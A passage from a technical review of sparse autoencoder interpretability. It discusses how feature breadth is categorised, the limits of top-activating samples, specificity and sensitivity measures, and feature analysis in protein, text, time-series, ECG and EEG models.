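| Periodic | Over half of the distances between activations take the same two values, there are more than 10 activations per sequence, and the median length of the top active region is below 10 |
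| Point | The median length of the top active region is 1 |
| Motif | The median length of the top active region is above 1 and below 20 (short), from 20 to below 50 (medium) or from 50 to below 300 (long), with mean coverage below 80% |
| Domain, or "whole" | Mean coverage is above 80% |
| Other | None of the above |

The rules combine run length with coverage, so a feature's category depends partly on the length of the proteins it appears in. A feature that marks a block of 100 residues counts as a domain feature if most of its proteins are 110 residues long, because it covers 91% of each. If they are 500 residues long, it covers 20% and counts as a long motif. A point feature may be active at many places in a protein. For example, a feature that marks every glutamine, a common amino acid, could count as a point feature as long as its strongest region is usually a single residue.

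Adams and colleagues measured diversity separately by testing whether a feature identifies a protein family, a group of proteins with a common evolutionary origin. They used Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database, and grouped similar sequences to reduce repetition. For each feature, they took the family of the protein with the highest activation. They then tried nine thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9 on a normalised scale, and chose the one that best separated that family from all other proteins. The score was

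$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

where $P$, the precision, is the share of proteins above the threshold that belong to the family, and $R$, the recall, is the share of the family that is above the threshold. These correspond to specificity and sensitivity as this reference uses the words. A feature counts as family-specific if $F_1$ exceeds 0.7, with the final evaluation on proteins held out from the choice of threshold.

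For example, suppose a family has 50 proteins and 60 proteins exceed the threshold, 42 of them from the family. Then $P$ is 0.70, $R$ is 0.84 and $F_1$ is 0.76, so the feature passes. A feature that is active on exactly half of the family and on nothing else fails, because its precision is 1 but its recall is 0.5, which gives an $F_1$ of 0.67. So a feature that fails the test isn't necessarily broad. It may respond to part of a family, or to two related families.

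Adams and colleagues show a feature that marks the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that break down penicillin and related antibiotics. It activates strongly on that family and marginally on similar structures elsewhere. Many of the family-specific features likewise activate weakly on most sequences and strongly on a single family. They are broad when measured by density but narrow when measured by the diversity of their top samples. The test depends on a high threshold to ignore the weak activations, whose meaning is a separate question. In contrast, a feature for disordered regions, which have no fixed structure, activates across many families.

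The mix of categories also depends on how the SAE was trained. Adams and colleagues varied three things:

- Layer: family-specific features were most common in early-to-middle layers of ESM-2. Features with long unbroken regions were more common in early layers, and features with shorter regions in later ones.
- Sparsity: a lower $k$, which allows fewer active features per residue, produced more family-specific features. Adams and colleagues suggest that these carry the most important signals for reconstruction.
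- Dictionary size: a larger dictionary contained more family-specific features, while the mix of activation patterns stayed much the same.

The last result is about the number of family-specific features. A larger dictionary has more features of most kinds, so a higher number doesn't by itself mean they make up a larger share of the dictionary.

Adams and colleagues also trained linear models to predict properties of proteins from the SAE activations. In the middle layers, the features most predictive of heat resistance simply recognised individual amino acids, including glutamine, whose absence biologists already associated with stability. One of the top features for predicting whether a protein works outside the cell was active only on cuticle proteins, which support the exoskeletons of insects. This feature helps because cuticle proteins are extracellular, but it reveals little about how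 cells export proteins in general.

### Text: 27 groups

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) sorted text features by three of the properties at once in *ContextBench*, a benchmark for methods that rewrite text to activate a chosen feature. They wanted to include many kinds of feature, so they picked 205 by hand from published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They rated each as low, medium or high on density, vocabulary diversity and locality (their term for extent), which gives 27 groups.

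A low-diversity feature might activate only on the word "off", while a high-diversity feature might activate on German text or a joyful mood. A local feature activates sharply on single tokens, such as question marks. A regional feature might activate on the definition of a class in Python code, and a global feature might activate on fiction or text in capitals.

Only density has numerical cut-offs, and these differ between the two SAE families:

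| SAEs | Features per SAE | Low density | High density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | about 16,000 | below 0.1% | above 0.5% |
| Llama Scope | about 131,000 | below 0.012% | above 0.061% |

A feature active on 0.08% of tokens would therefore be low-density in Gemma Scope and high-density in Llama Scope. Graham and colleagues scaled the cut-offs to the size of the SAE. In a TopK SAE with $n$ features, $k$ are active at each position, so the average density is $k/n$. An SAE with eight times as many features and the same $k$ has one-eighth the average density, so a single cut-off for both would mostly separate large SAEs from small ones.

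They also discarded features active on more than 2% or less than 0.001% of tokens, because results for features that are almost always or almost never active would be hard to interpret. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but it means the 27 groups don't cover the whole range of features in an SAE.

The ratings for diversity and locality depend on judgement. For example, a numeral detector is listed as low in diversity because numerals are one kind of thing, but they are many different tokens, so the same feature could score as diverse on a token-based measure such as the purity score of Cho and colleagues. The groups are uneven, with 4 to 21 features each. Fifty features are both local and low in diversity, while only 12 are local and high in diversity. (The published counts add up to 207 instead of 205.) Graham and colleagues chose features that they found interesting and varied, so the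 counts can't show how common each kind is in the SAEs.

### What a broad feature may be

A feature that is active on many inputs may represent a general concept, mix several concepts or be a product of the training method, and we can't tell which from its statistics. Lim and colleagues note that a frequently active feature in the image model CLIP may represent a common concept or be uninterpretable noise. In their SAE, a large cluster of features that were active often and strongly contained more interpretable features than the cluster of rarely and weakly active ones. Interpretable features could also have high entropy over image classes. These tended to match a style that images of many classes shared, while those with low entropy tended to match a specific class.

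In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense features in language models, meaning those active on more than 10% of tokens, are products of SAE training. They removed the directions that the dense features represent from the activations of one layer of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of sparser features did not have this effect. This is good evidence that the density comes from the model's own activations.

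Several of these features have identifiable roles. Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, paragraph or document, which is relevant at every position. Another is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 output tokens it affects most begin with R. Its top samples could look unrelated because the feature concerns the next token.

Other dense features seem to change their meaning with the text. Sun and colleagues describe a pair that pointed in nearly opposite directions. In one document they seemed to track facts about a casino and the search for a buyer, and in another, healthcare and a press conference. To test this, the researchers turned up each feature while the model continued a text, and a language model judged which feature's examples the continuation resembled more. It rated 4.3% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text and 71.1% when they came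 from other texts. Top samples from many documents would make this pair look like a mixture of unrelated topics, although the features had a consistent effect within each document. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the features might instead represent some general property that is hard to describe.

ContextBench would have excluded all these features because they are active on more than 2% of tokens. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a study of image models, sets a lower cut-off of 1% for dense features. A feature with a density of 5% would therefore count as dense in that study and be excluded from ContextBench, but Sun and colleagues would not classify it as dense.

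### What a narrow feature may be

A narrow feature may represent a specific concept or a rare fragment that another training run would not reproduce. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They called a feature stable if a close match appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. On average, unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens and stable features on 0.44%. Automated descriptions mentioned substrings, or parts of words, for 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones.

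Low density alone could explain why an unstable feature has little effect on the model. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but removing the unstable features still worsened the model's predictions much less. Low diversity, however, is a poor guide to stability. Both groups contained features with low and high token entropy, and the stable group included some features for single words.

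Together, the unstable features covered much the same part of the activation space in each run, but each SAE divided it differently, so they were not simply noise. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes a related way that training can produce narrow features. If the model represents something that varies continuously, an SAE can slightly reduce its loss by covering it with many features that are each active on a small part. For example, if the model represents the direction of a curve, one SAE might use four features that each cover 90 degrees, and a larger one might use 36 that each cover 10 degrees. The larger SAE's features are narrower, although the model is the same.

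Diversity also changes with the dataset. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) measures it by token concentration, the share of a feature's total activation that comes from its top 30 tokens. A feature counts as highly token-dependent if this share exceeds one half, as it did for 30% to 78% of the features studied, depending on the model, layer and dataset. For the same model and layer, concentration was generally lower on s1K, a collection of reasoning problems, than on a dataset of more general questions.

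Far fewer features count as narrow under stricter definitions. Cho and colleagues counted a feature as single-token only if it passed three tests. One test used the gap ratio, $(v_1 - v_2)/v_1$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the activations of the two strongest tokens. Only 1.48% of the features in their GPT-2 SAEs passed all three.

The lowest cut-offs also need a large dataset. *From Activation to Intervention* calls a feature almost dead if its density is below one in 10 million. The 9,250 positions in the speech test set are too few to establish that.

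## What do the top samples hide about the rest of a feature's activations?

Top-activating samples are a small and unusual part of what activates a feature. If a feature is active on 10,000 positions in a dataset, its top 20 are 0.2% of them. Suppose the strongest 5%, or 500 positions, are about chess and the other 9,500 are about something else. The top 20 will all be about chess and will look coherent. A researcher who reads further down the ranking will still see only chess until they pass the 500th sample.

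Random sampling has the opposite weakness, because it can miss what activates the feature most strongly. Twenty positions drawn at random from the 10,000 contain one about chess on average, but about 36% of the time they contain none.

Both kinds of sample come from positions where the feature is active, so they can't show whether the feature misses most of the chess in the dataset. They also don't show what would activate it in a different dataset.

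### The interpretability illusion

A unit can seem to mean something completely different when the dataset changes. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, using a language model that represents a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and ran 624,712 sentences through the model from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

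Among the Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about what various songs mean. Among the question-answering passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a case or pocket. Each list suggests a clear but different meaning for the neuron.

Pairs of annotators measured how common this was by reading sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets for neurons but only 14% of the sets of random sentences. The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Both annotators also found a pattern in 82% of the top-activating sets for random directions in the vector space, so a coherent list is weak evidence that the model uses a direction.

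Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. The four datasets occupy separate regions of the space, and within each region, sentences with similar content lie close together. So the far end of almost any direction falls in a cluster of similar sentences, and that cluster is different for each dataset. The annotators also contributed to the illusion. One found 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another found 40 patterns in 25 directions.

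Some of the patterns did reflect the direction itself, but usually only within one dataset. For 915 common tokens, the researchers tested whether a token became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs within a single dataset, and for 1.9% in all four datasets.

An SAE feature should be less prone to this than a BERT neuron. The neuron has a value for every sentence, so every dataset has a top ten, whereas a sparse feature for songs would be inactive on most text without songs. But the feature may still be weakly active on something else, and a page that shows samples without their activations would hide how weak they are. The activations would often have given a clue in BERT as well. In 62% of comparisons between two datasets, every sentence in one top ten activated the neuron more than any sentence in the other.

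### Specificity across the activation range

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) looked for the same problem within one dataset by comparing strong activations with weak ones. The team trained an SAE with 4,096 features on a small one-layer language model. They divided the range from zero to each feature's maximum into 11 equal intervals and drew samples from all of them. One team member then scored how well each interval fitted an overall hypothesis about the feature or neuron, without knowing which of the two it was. The scoring was slow and covered 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons.

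The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons, where a score above 8 meant quite interpretable. For features, intervals of higher activation fitted the hypothesis better than intervals of lower activation.

Some concepts are simple enough for a program to recognise, so the team could measure specificity, which is how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The share is only 25% when the feature is barely active, but 98% when the activation is above 5. Even 25% is about 190 times the rate in the training data, so the weak activations still carry some information about Arabic.

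A low score can also result from a flaw in the test. For a feature that responds to DNA sequences, the program detected only unbroken strings of the letters A, C, G and T. Its output often didn't match the feature's at low activations. When Bricken and colleagues read a sample of the mismatches, all but two were DNA sequences that the program had missed, for example because they contained spaces.

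In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied SAEs to a far larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. No simple program can recognise concepts such as brain science or transport infrastructure, so they had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features, on a scale from 0 (the feature's description was irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it clearly fitted).

The strongest activations all fitted their features' meanings well, and the ratings fell as activation weakened. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was weakly active on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. A feature for transport infrastructure was weakly active on instructions about which holes to use for particular mechanical parts. The team had picked these four features because their meanings were straightforward, so the ratings may be higher than those for a typical feature.

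Templeton and colleagues give several possible reasons for the fall. Activation may reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present, or the feature may respond more to central examples than to related ones. The SAE may have separated the concepts badly, or other directions may interfere. The description may also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low activations. We can't tell from the ratings which of these apply, although only the last is purely a mistake in the description.

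### Do weak activations matter?

Critics argue that a description is wrong if it fails on most of a feature's activations, even if it fits the top ones well. Robert Aizi (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, estimated by eye from the published graph that the name "Golden Gate Bridge" fits less than 10% of that feature's activations. By Anthropic's own ratings, the text at a typical activation has nothing to do with the bridge. Aizi worries that a monitoring system that shut down an AI whenever a "code error" feature was active would cause many false alarms, and that raising the threshold would let real errors through.

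Anthropic's researchers reply that strong activations affect the model's output most. For the one-layer model, this argument is nearly exact, because a feature's effect on output token scores is proportional to its activation, apart from a normalisation step. For larger models, Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the argument relies on conjecture and heuristic arguments. Templeton and colleagues add that setting weak activations to zero can improve specificity without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse.

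The two sides are partly measuring different things. Let $z_i$ be the activation at active position $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the concept is present there and 0 if not. With $N$ active positions, specificity can be counted by position or weighted by activation:

$$S_{\text{count}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i, \qquad S_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i z_i c_i}{\sum_i z_i}.$$

Take an invented feature with 10,000 active positions:

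| Activation | Positions | Mean activation | Concept present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 9,000 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Medium | 800 | 3 | 60% |
| Strong | 200 | 8 | 98% |

Reading only the top samples gives a specificity of about 98%. Averaging the three bands equally, as sampling by interval tends to do, gives 59%. Weighting by activation gives 46%, assuming that presence doesn't depend on strength within a band, and weighting by number of positions gives 25%. A weak activation is only a sixteenth the size of a strong one, so it can matter less at any one position, but the weak band supplies 53% of the total activation and can matter more across the dataset.

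Weak activations might also make sense only in combination with other features. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City without a feature for it. Similarly, a weak activation of the bridge feature might combine with others to represent a different landmark in San Francisco. The weak activation would then be useful to the model, but a researcher who examined one feature at a time would see only a bridge feature active on text about something else. Describing it as a bridge feature would not explain what it does at those positions.

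A feature may also represent different things at different activation strengths. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) reports that when a language model's neuron responds to several concepts, the activations for each concept tend to fall in their own range, with little overlap. Changing activations only within one concept's range disrupted the other concepts less than changing the whole neuron did. SAE features may not behave this way, since SAE training is meant to separate concepts. Cunningham and colleagues compared their apostrophe feature with a model dimension, and only the dimension represented different things at different strengths.

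Failure at low activations refutes a description only if the description claims to cover them. "This feature detects the Golden Gate Bridge" is false if most of the feature's activations have nothing to do with the bridge. "When this feature is above half its maximum, the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge" may still be true, and it specifies the range of activations that the evidence covers.

### When the feature should be active but isn't

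Sensitivity is how reliably a feature is active when the proposed concept is present. Top samples give no information about it, because they exclude every position where the feature is inactive. For example, Cunningham and colleagues' apostrophe feature is inactive on some apostrophes. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature was inactive on five examples of "al-", Arabic for "the", and a different Arabic feature was active on those five.

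Measuring sensitivity requires a supply of texts that contain the concept, and earlier methods usually found them with a written description. If the feature was then inactive, either the feature or the description could be at fault. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided descriptions altogether. For each feature, they:

1. searched 2 million tokens of text and collected 15 short snippets that activated it, ten with the highest activations and five sampled with a preference for higher activations;
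2. gave the snippets to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and asked for new texts with the same shared properties and the same variety;
3. ran ten of the new texts through the original model and recorded the share that activated the feature at all.

In an SAE with about a million features on Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features tested had a high interpretability score. Most of these were active on more than half of the new texts, but 82 (6%) were active on half or fewer, including 23 that were active on no more than a fifth. Those 82 features would still look good on an inspection page.

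Poor new texts could have caused these results, so human raters compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with real snippets that had activated it. They judged 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the real snippets, and gave the same rating to 83% of real snippets used as a control. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated. The format may still have caused some failures, because a few texts began with the word that should have activated the feature and so gave it no earlier context. This may explain three of the eight interpretable features that scored zero.

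Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity. The average was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features are active, and it also appeared in seven other sets of smaller SAEs, each of a different type. They describe one known cause of low sensitivity, feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "maths" is inactive because a more specific one, such as "algebra", is active. A larger dictionary has room for more specific features, so absorption could explain part of the decline.

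These averages leave out most of the features. The researchers dropped any feature with fewer than 15 activating snippets, and any that was inactive on more than 10% of its own snippets after the snippets were cut to about 20 tokens. This removed 51% of features from the SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% from those with a million, so the figure of 0.85 to 0.87 covers only about a fifth of the features in the largest SAEs, mainly common ones that need little context. The decline held at several settings of the second filter, but the sensitivity of the rare and context-dependent features is unknown.

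### Coffee and coffins

A description can also fit the top samples for the wrong reason. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined public SAEs for the language model Llama 3.1 8B, using descriptions that another model had written from activating samples. One feature, described as "references to coffee", was active on the token "coff", which begins both "coffee" and "coffin".

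The feature's effect on the output was also specific to the token. Given the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the unmodified model continued with "coffin". When the researchers strongly suppressed the feature, the model avoided the token "coff" and used other words for the object, such as "casket". A feature described as "Morocco" was similarly active on "mor" in "morsel" and "morals".

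The wrong description probably arose because most text mentions coffee far more often than coffins. The samples would then be mostly or entirely about coffee, and nothing in them would show whether the feature responds to the drink or the token. Another feature, described as "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after "cup of" and "drank", even when the next word was "poison". In ordinary text, "cup of" and "drank" nearly always come before a drink.

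Ronge and colleagues also found five features in one layer whose descriptions all concerned coffee. They wrote ten words or phrases for each description, such as "WiFi" for the feature about café culture, and measured how strongly all five features responded. The feature that a list was written for responded most strongly in only two of the five cases. The test was small, and short phrases may not activate a feature that needs a word like "drank" before them. The examples show that such mistakes occur but not how often, since the researchers looked for illustrative cases instead of taking a random sample. They also found features whose activations and effects matched their descriptions well, including one for regret and sadness.

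### Repairs and their limits

Sampling across the activation range can reveal a change of topic between strong and weak activations. Sampling from evenly spaced intervals, as Gorton did for images, ensures that the strongest activations appear. Sampling from groups of equal size gives a better picture of typical activations but can obscure the strongest. In the invented feature above, the top tenth would mix all 200 strong activations with the 800 medium ones. Printing the share of activations in each interval, as Aizi suggests, lets the reader see both the strongest activations and which strengths are typical.

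Reading more samples takes human raters longer. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) proposes using a model to select the most informative inputs for them, instead of showing them only the strongest. However, any sample of active positions is limited to what the dataset contains and can't be used to measure sensitivity. A random sample can also miss rare activations. If one in 500 of the coffee feature's activations were on a coffin, a random sample of 100 would include no coffins about 82% of the time.

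Near misses for testing a description can come from the SAE itself, because dictionaries contain groups of closely related features. One test in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability reports, deals with these groups by checking whether a feature's strongest samples are enough to predict which other samples will activate it. But people or language models writing near misses have to guess what else might activate the feature. Someone testing a coffee feature would probably try tea and cocoa, which are close to coffee in meaning. Those samples would not expose the coffin error, which depends on spelling.

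New inputs can test a feature in situations missing from the original dataset. The simplest approach is to repeat the search on a different collection of text, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend, which could have exposed the three meanings of neuron 221. Generating texts is more targeted, and it is the only one of these methods that can measure sensitivity to a concept that is rare in the available data. But generated texts share the bias of the samples used to produce them. At least ten of the 15 snippets that Tian and colleagues gave the language model were top-activating. For the chess feature at the start of this section, the new texts would be almost entirely about chess, and the feature could score 1.0 without anyone learning what activates it at the other 9,500 positions.

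## What do top-activating samples show in time series and brain recordings?

A sample from a sensor or an electrode is a series of numbers, and when plotted it can often be described only vaguely, as "rising" or "jagged" for example. Most researchers who study such data therefore rely less on looking at samples and more on checking whether a feature's activations vary with computed properties of the signal or with information recorded alongside it.

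### Why a window of numbers is hard to read

Unlike a word, a sensor reading of 0.7 means little out of context. *Beyond Black Boxes* notes that neural recordings lack a predefined vocabulary, which makes it hard to identify patterns that recur across sessions, subjects or brain regions. Some forecasting models convert values into tokens, but each token represents only a value's size.

Several properties also occur together in every window. Electricity demand, for example, rises in the morning and repeats every 24 hours. If a feature's top ten windows all show a weekday morning, we can't tell from the windows alone whether the feature responds to the upward slope, the daily cycle, the level of demand or the size of the fluctuations.

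When data has many channels, the pattern may lie in how they relate to each other. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, studied intensive-care records that cover 48 hours and up to 135 variables, which at one value per hour would be up to 6,480 entries per patient. They argue that extracting a coherent concept from such records is infeasible without knowing which variables and what period to examine.

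Normalisation can also make the original values a misleading guide to what the model received. Many models subtract a window's mean and divide by its standard deviation before processing it. The windows 100, 102, 104, 106 and 1, 3, 5, 7 then become the same four numbers: −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. In the original values, one window rises by 6% and the other sevenfold, but this difference can't affect the feature. Normalisation also turns a tiny fluctuation in a nearly constant signal into a large swing.

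In *TSAE*, Liu and Xie (2026) made top samples easier to read by plotting windows with negligible activation beside them. They studied PatchTST, a forecasting model that divides each series into short patches. For each feature, they chose four windows from different samples and rejected any that overlapped or lay close together, so that one event could not fill the list. They also compared activations with computed properties of the signal. Two features followed the steepness of the slope, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.72, and two followed the volatility of one variable, both with correlations of 0.60. Liu and Xie selected these examples for their high correlations, so they are not typical.

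### Heart recordings, where a vocabulary exists

Electrocardiograms (ECGs) are easier to interpret because cardiologists have names for the parts of a heartbeat and for many abnormal rhythms. *CADENCE* (Duan, Naik and colleagues, 2026) trained an SAE with 8,192 features on a model of 12-lead ECGs. The model treats each tenth of a second in each lead as a token, so a ten-second recording has 1,200 tokens. One feature activates on premature ventricular contractions (early, unusually wide beats) but not on the normal beats around them.

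Another feature identifies slow heart rates. It is active along the flat baseline between beats, so a plot of only the active stretch would show an almost straight line. The long gap between beats reveals the slow rate, but readers can see its length only if the plot includes the beats on either side.

Duan and colleagues had a language model describe features from their top samples and then predict activations on new recordings from the description alone. Across 1,000 features, the median rank correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.65, and the correlation exceeded 0.3 for 92% of them. This is good evidence that many of the descriptions are informative. However, the 1,000 were drawn from 2,991 features that had passed filters for being active often enough, strongly enough and in a specific enough set of leads, so the result doesn't cover the other 63% of the dictionary.

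They also report that the best SAE feature for a diagnosis separated patients with and without it better than the model's best single dimension did, with an average AUROC of 0.88 against 0.78 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But they chose the best of 8,192 features and the best of 768 dimensions by their scores on the test set, so the SAE had more chances to get a high score by luck.

*ECG-InterpBench* (Duan and Qiu, 2026) avoids this problem by using training records to choose a feature for each of 49 measurements computed from the waveform, then scoring that feature on different patients. At the final layers of six ECG models, the average correlation between a measurement and its chosen feature ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. A correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about 19% of the variation in a measurement. The features carry information about the measurements, but calling one "the feature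 for" a measurement would usually overstate the match.

### Chronos: labels from synthetic series

Most time series lack an established vocabulary like the one cardiologists use, but researchers can create one by generating signals with known properties. *Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) did this for Chronos-T5-Large, a forecasting model with 710 million parameters. Chronos normalises each value of a series and assigns it to one of 4,096 bins. An encoder then processes the past values and a decoder generates the forecast.

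Mishra trained TopK SAEs at six points in the model, with 8,192 features and $k = 64$ at each. The synthetic series contained trends, seasonal cycles, level shifts (sudden steps to a new value), frequency sweeps and noise of varying strength. Let $y_c$ be the known value of property $c$ on these series. The labelling rule amounts to

$$\text{label}(j) = \arg\max_c\ \mathrm{corr}(z_j, y_c),$$

with the label "unknown" if the highest correlation is below a threshold. There are ten properties, including separate ones for upward and downward trends and for high and low frequencies.

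This rule has an advantage over reading top samples, because a correlation uses the whole activation range and the positions where the feature is inactive. Only 8,462 of the 49,152 features (17.2%) received a label, and the share varied greatly between the six points:

| Extraction point | Features labelled | Most common label |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder block 5 | 4.9% | High frequency (97 features) |
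| Encoder block 11 | 25.8% | Upward level shift (1,024) |
| Encoder block 23 | 59.8% | Seasonality (1,439) |
| Decoder block 11 | 3.1% | Low frequency (83) |
| Decoder block 11, cross-attention | 4.2% | Seasonality (91) |
| Decoder block 23 | 5.5% | Low volatility (94) |

The final encoder layer may have more labelled features than the earlier layers because it uses more of its dictionary. Mishra reports that 4.8% of features were active at block 5, 23.3% at block 11 and 54.0% at block 23, which is close to the labelled share in each case. If the active and labelled features largely coincide, almost every active feature got a label, and most of the "unknown" features in the encoder were inactive. Mishra instead interprets the results as a hierarchy in which early layers represent simple frequency information, the middle layer detects changes and the final layer holds the richest set of concepts.

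The labels can also be wrong, because different properties produce similar signals. A steady upward ramp has a correlation of 0.87 with a step that occurs halfway through it, so a feature that follows the ramp could pass a fairly strict threshold for "upward level shift" if no other property matched it better. Block 11 has 1,024 features labelled as upward shifts but fewer than ten labelled as downward ones, which looks odd for a layer that detects changes in general. This may be a real asymmetry in the model or a product of the labelling.

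Correlation can't reveal a property that isn't on the list. Mishra describes the classifier as heuristic, and an earlier version labelled 15.3% of features. "Unknown" therefore means only that this test couldn't label a feature, which may still be interpretable.

### What the Chronos ablations measured

Mishra also tested whether the features affect forecasts. Each test encoded the activations, set one feature to zero, decoded the result and put it back into the running model. Mishra scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a forecast's range of possible values with what happened and is lower for better forecasts. All 392 ablations, across three encoder layers, made the score worse, and Mishra concludes that every tested feature matters.

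The results for the final encoder layer cast doubt on this. In a run of 200 features, ablating each feature on its own raised the CRPS by about 2.37, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across features. When Mishra progressively removed the features, the CRPS went from 3.59 to 3.58. If the individual effects added up, removing all 200 would have raised it by 474.

A likely explanation, which is an inference from these numbers, is that the ablations mostly measured the SAE's reconstruction error. Mishra compared each ablated model with the original model, so the measured change has two parts:

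$$\Delta_j = \underbrace{(\text{CRPS}_{\text{SAE}} - \text{CRPS}_{\text{original}})}_{\text{cost of inserting the SAE}} + \underbrace{(\text{CRPS}_{\text{ablated},\,j} - \text{CRPS}_{\text{SAE}})}_{\text{effect of feature } j}.$$

Inserting the SAE adds the same error whichever feature is removed. If it adds about 2.37 and the individual features have almost no effect, every ablation will appear to increase the error by about the same amount. The progressive test will stay flat because its first measurement already includes the SAE. The original model's error would then be about 1.22, and inserting the SAE would roughly triple it.

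The starting points of the progressive tests fit this explanation. In the smaller runs, Mishra used the same model and settings at three encoder blocks, so the unmodified model should score about the same each time. But with the first feature removed, the scores began at 7.05, 2.61 and 3.62. Differences in how accurately the SAEs reconstruct their layers could produce this spread, although removing the first feature would also contribute. Measuring the model with the SAE inserted and no feature removed would separate the two effects. Liu and Xie used that baseline for their ablations of PatchTST.

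An SAE can lose a lot of the information in a forecasting model's activations. *TimeSAE* reports an $R^2$ of 0.79 on MOMENT-1-large, so its SAE missed about a fifth of the variation in the activations.

The claim that some features matter is better supported. Progressively removing 64 features raised the CRPS from 2.61 to 25.32 at encoder block 11, and from 7.05 to 21.54 at block 5. A constant reconstruction error can't explain either increase. The size of individual effects is less certain. The largest was 38.61, for one feature at block 11, but that run was small, with 256 windows and four forecast samples. At the final layer, a run of that size gave effects of up to 11.65, while the run with 1,024 windows and eight samples gave none above 2.44. If features were ranked the same way in both runs, the 64 in the small run were among the 200 in the large one, and most of their apparent differences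 were noise.

*Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models* found redundant components in the intermediate layers of several leading forecasting models, which is another, independent reason to doubt that every feature is necessary.

### Brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp, which also pick up eye movements and muscle activity. In *Assessing learned features of Deep Learning applied to EEG*, Truong, Makeig and Delorme (2021) looked for the samples that most activated the two output neurons of a network that classifies people as male or female. The network was right for about 81% of samples. One of the top samples for "female" was dominated by slow drifts that probably came from eye movements. This could be evidence that the network relies on eye movements, or it could just be one bad recording.

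Truong and colleagues then added up the activations for each person, chose the 20 people with the highest totals in each category and averaged their frequency spectra. The averages showed differences between the sexes, largest near 10 Hz, that were not apparent in the individual traces. Spectra let researchers describe EEG in terms they already use, such as the theta (4–8 Hz) and alpha (about 8–12 Hz) frequency bands. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) extends this approach to 63 computed features, which cover the signal's frequencies, shape and complexity, and the relations between channels.

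Once a band has a name, a researcher can remove it from the recording and see which features change. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, show how this test can mislead. They used two EEG models and an image model that received EEG recordings as pictures. With three datasets and three depths in each model, this gave 27 combinations, each with its own SAE. They removed the 8–12 Hz band from each recording and, as a control, the equally wide band at 30–34 Hz. If $f_j$ is the density of feature $j$ over tokens, their measure is

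$$R = \frac{\text{mean}_j\,\big|f_j^{\text{alpha removed}} - f_j^{\text{original}}\big|}{\text{mean}_j\,\big|f_j^{\text{control removed}} - f_j^{\text{original}}\big|}.$$

The average ratio was 7.33, and it exceeded 1 in all 27 combinations. However, removing alpha also changed the signal three to eight times as much as removing the control band, because EEG signals have much more power at low frequencies. The ratios are therefore weaker evidence that the SAEs represent alpha activity than they appear.

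To allow for this, Cao and colleagues weakened the larger edit in each recording until both changed the signal equally. They did so by blending the edited signal $x'$ with the original $x$:

$$x(\lambda) = (1 - \lambda)\,x + \lambda\,x'.$$

The squared difference from the original is then $\lambda^2$ times its full value, so an edit with 64 times the squared effect of the control needs $\lambda = 1/8$ to match it. In one dataset, the typical alpha edit kept 12% of its strength. After matching, the average ratio fell to 1.42, and 19 of the 27 combinations were above 1. The image model averaged 1.02, so its features were barely selective for alpha.

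The remaining result depends on how one defines edits of equal size. Dividing the response to each full-strength edit by the spectral energy it removed gave an alpha-to-control ratio of 0.28, which would mean that the features were less sensitive to alpha than to the control. One dataset also had only two test subjects, and another had only four.

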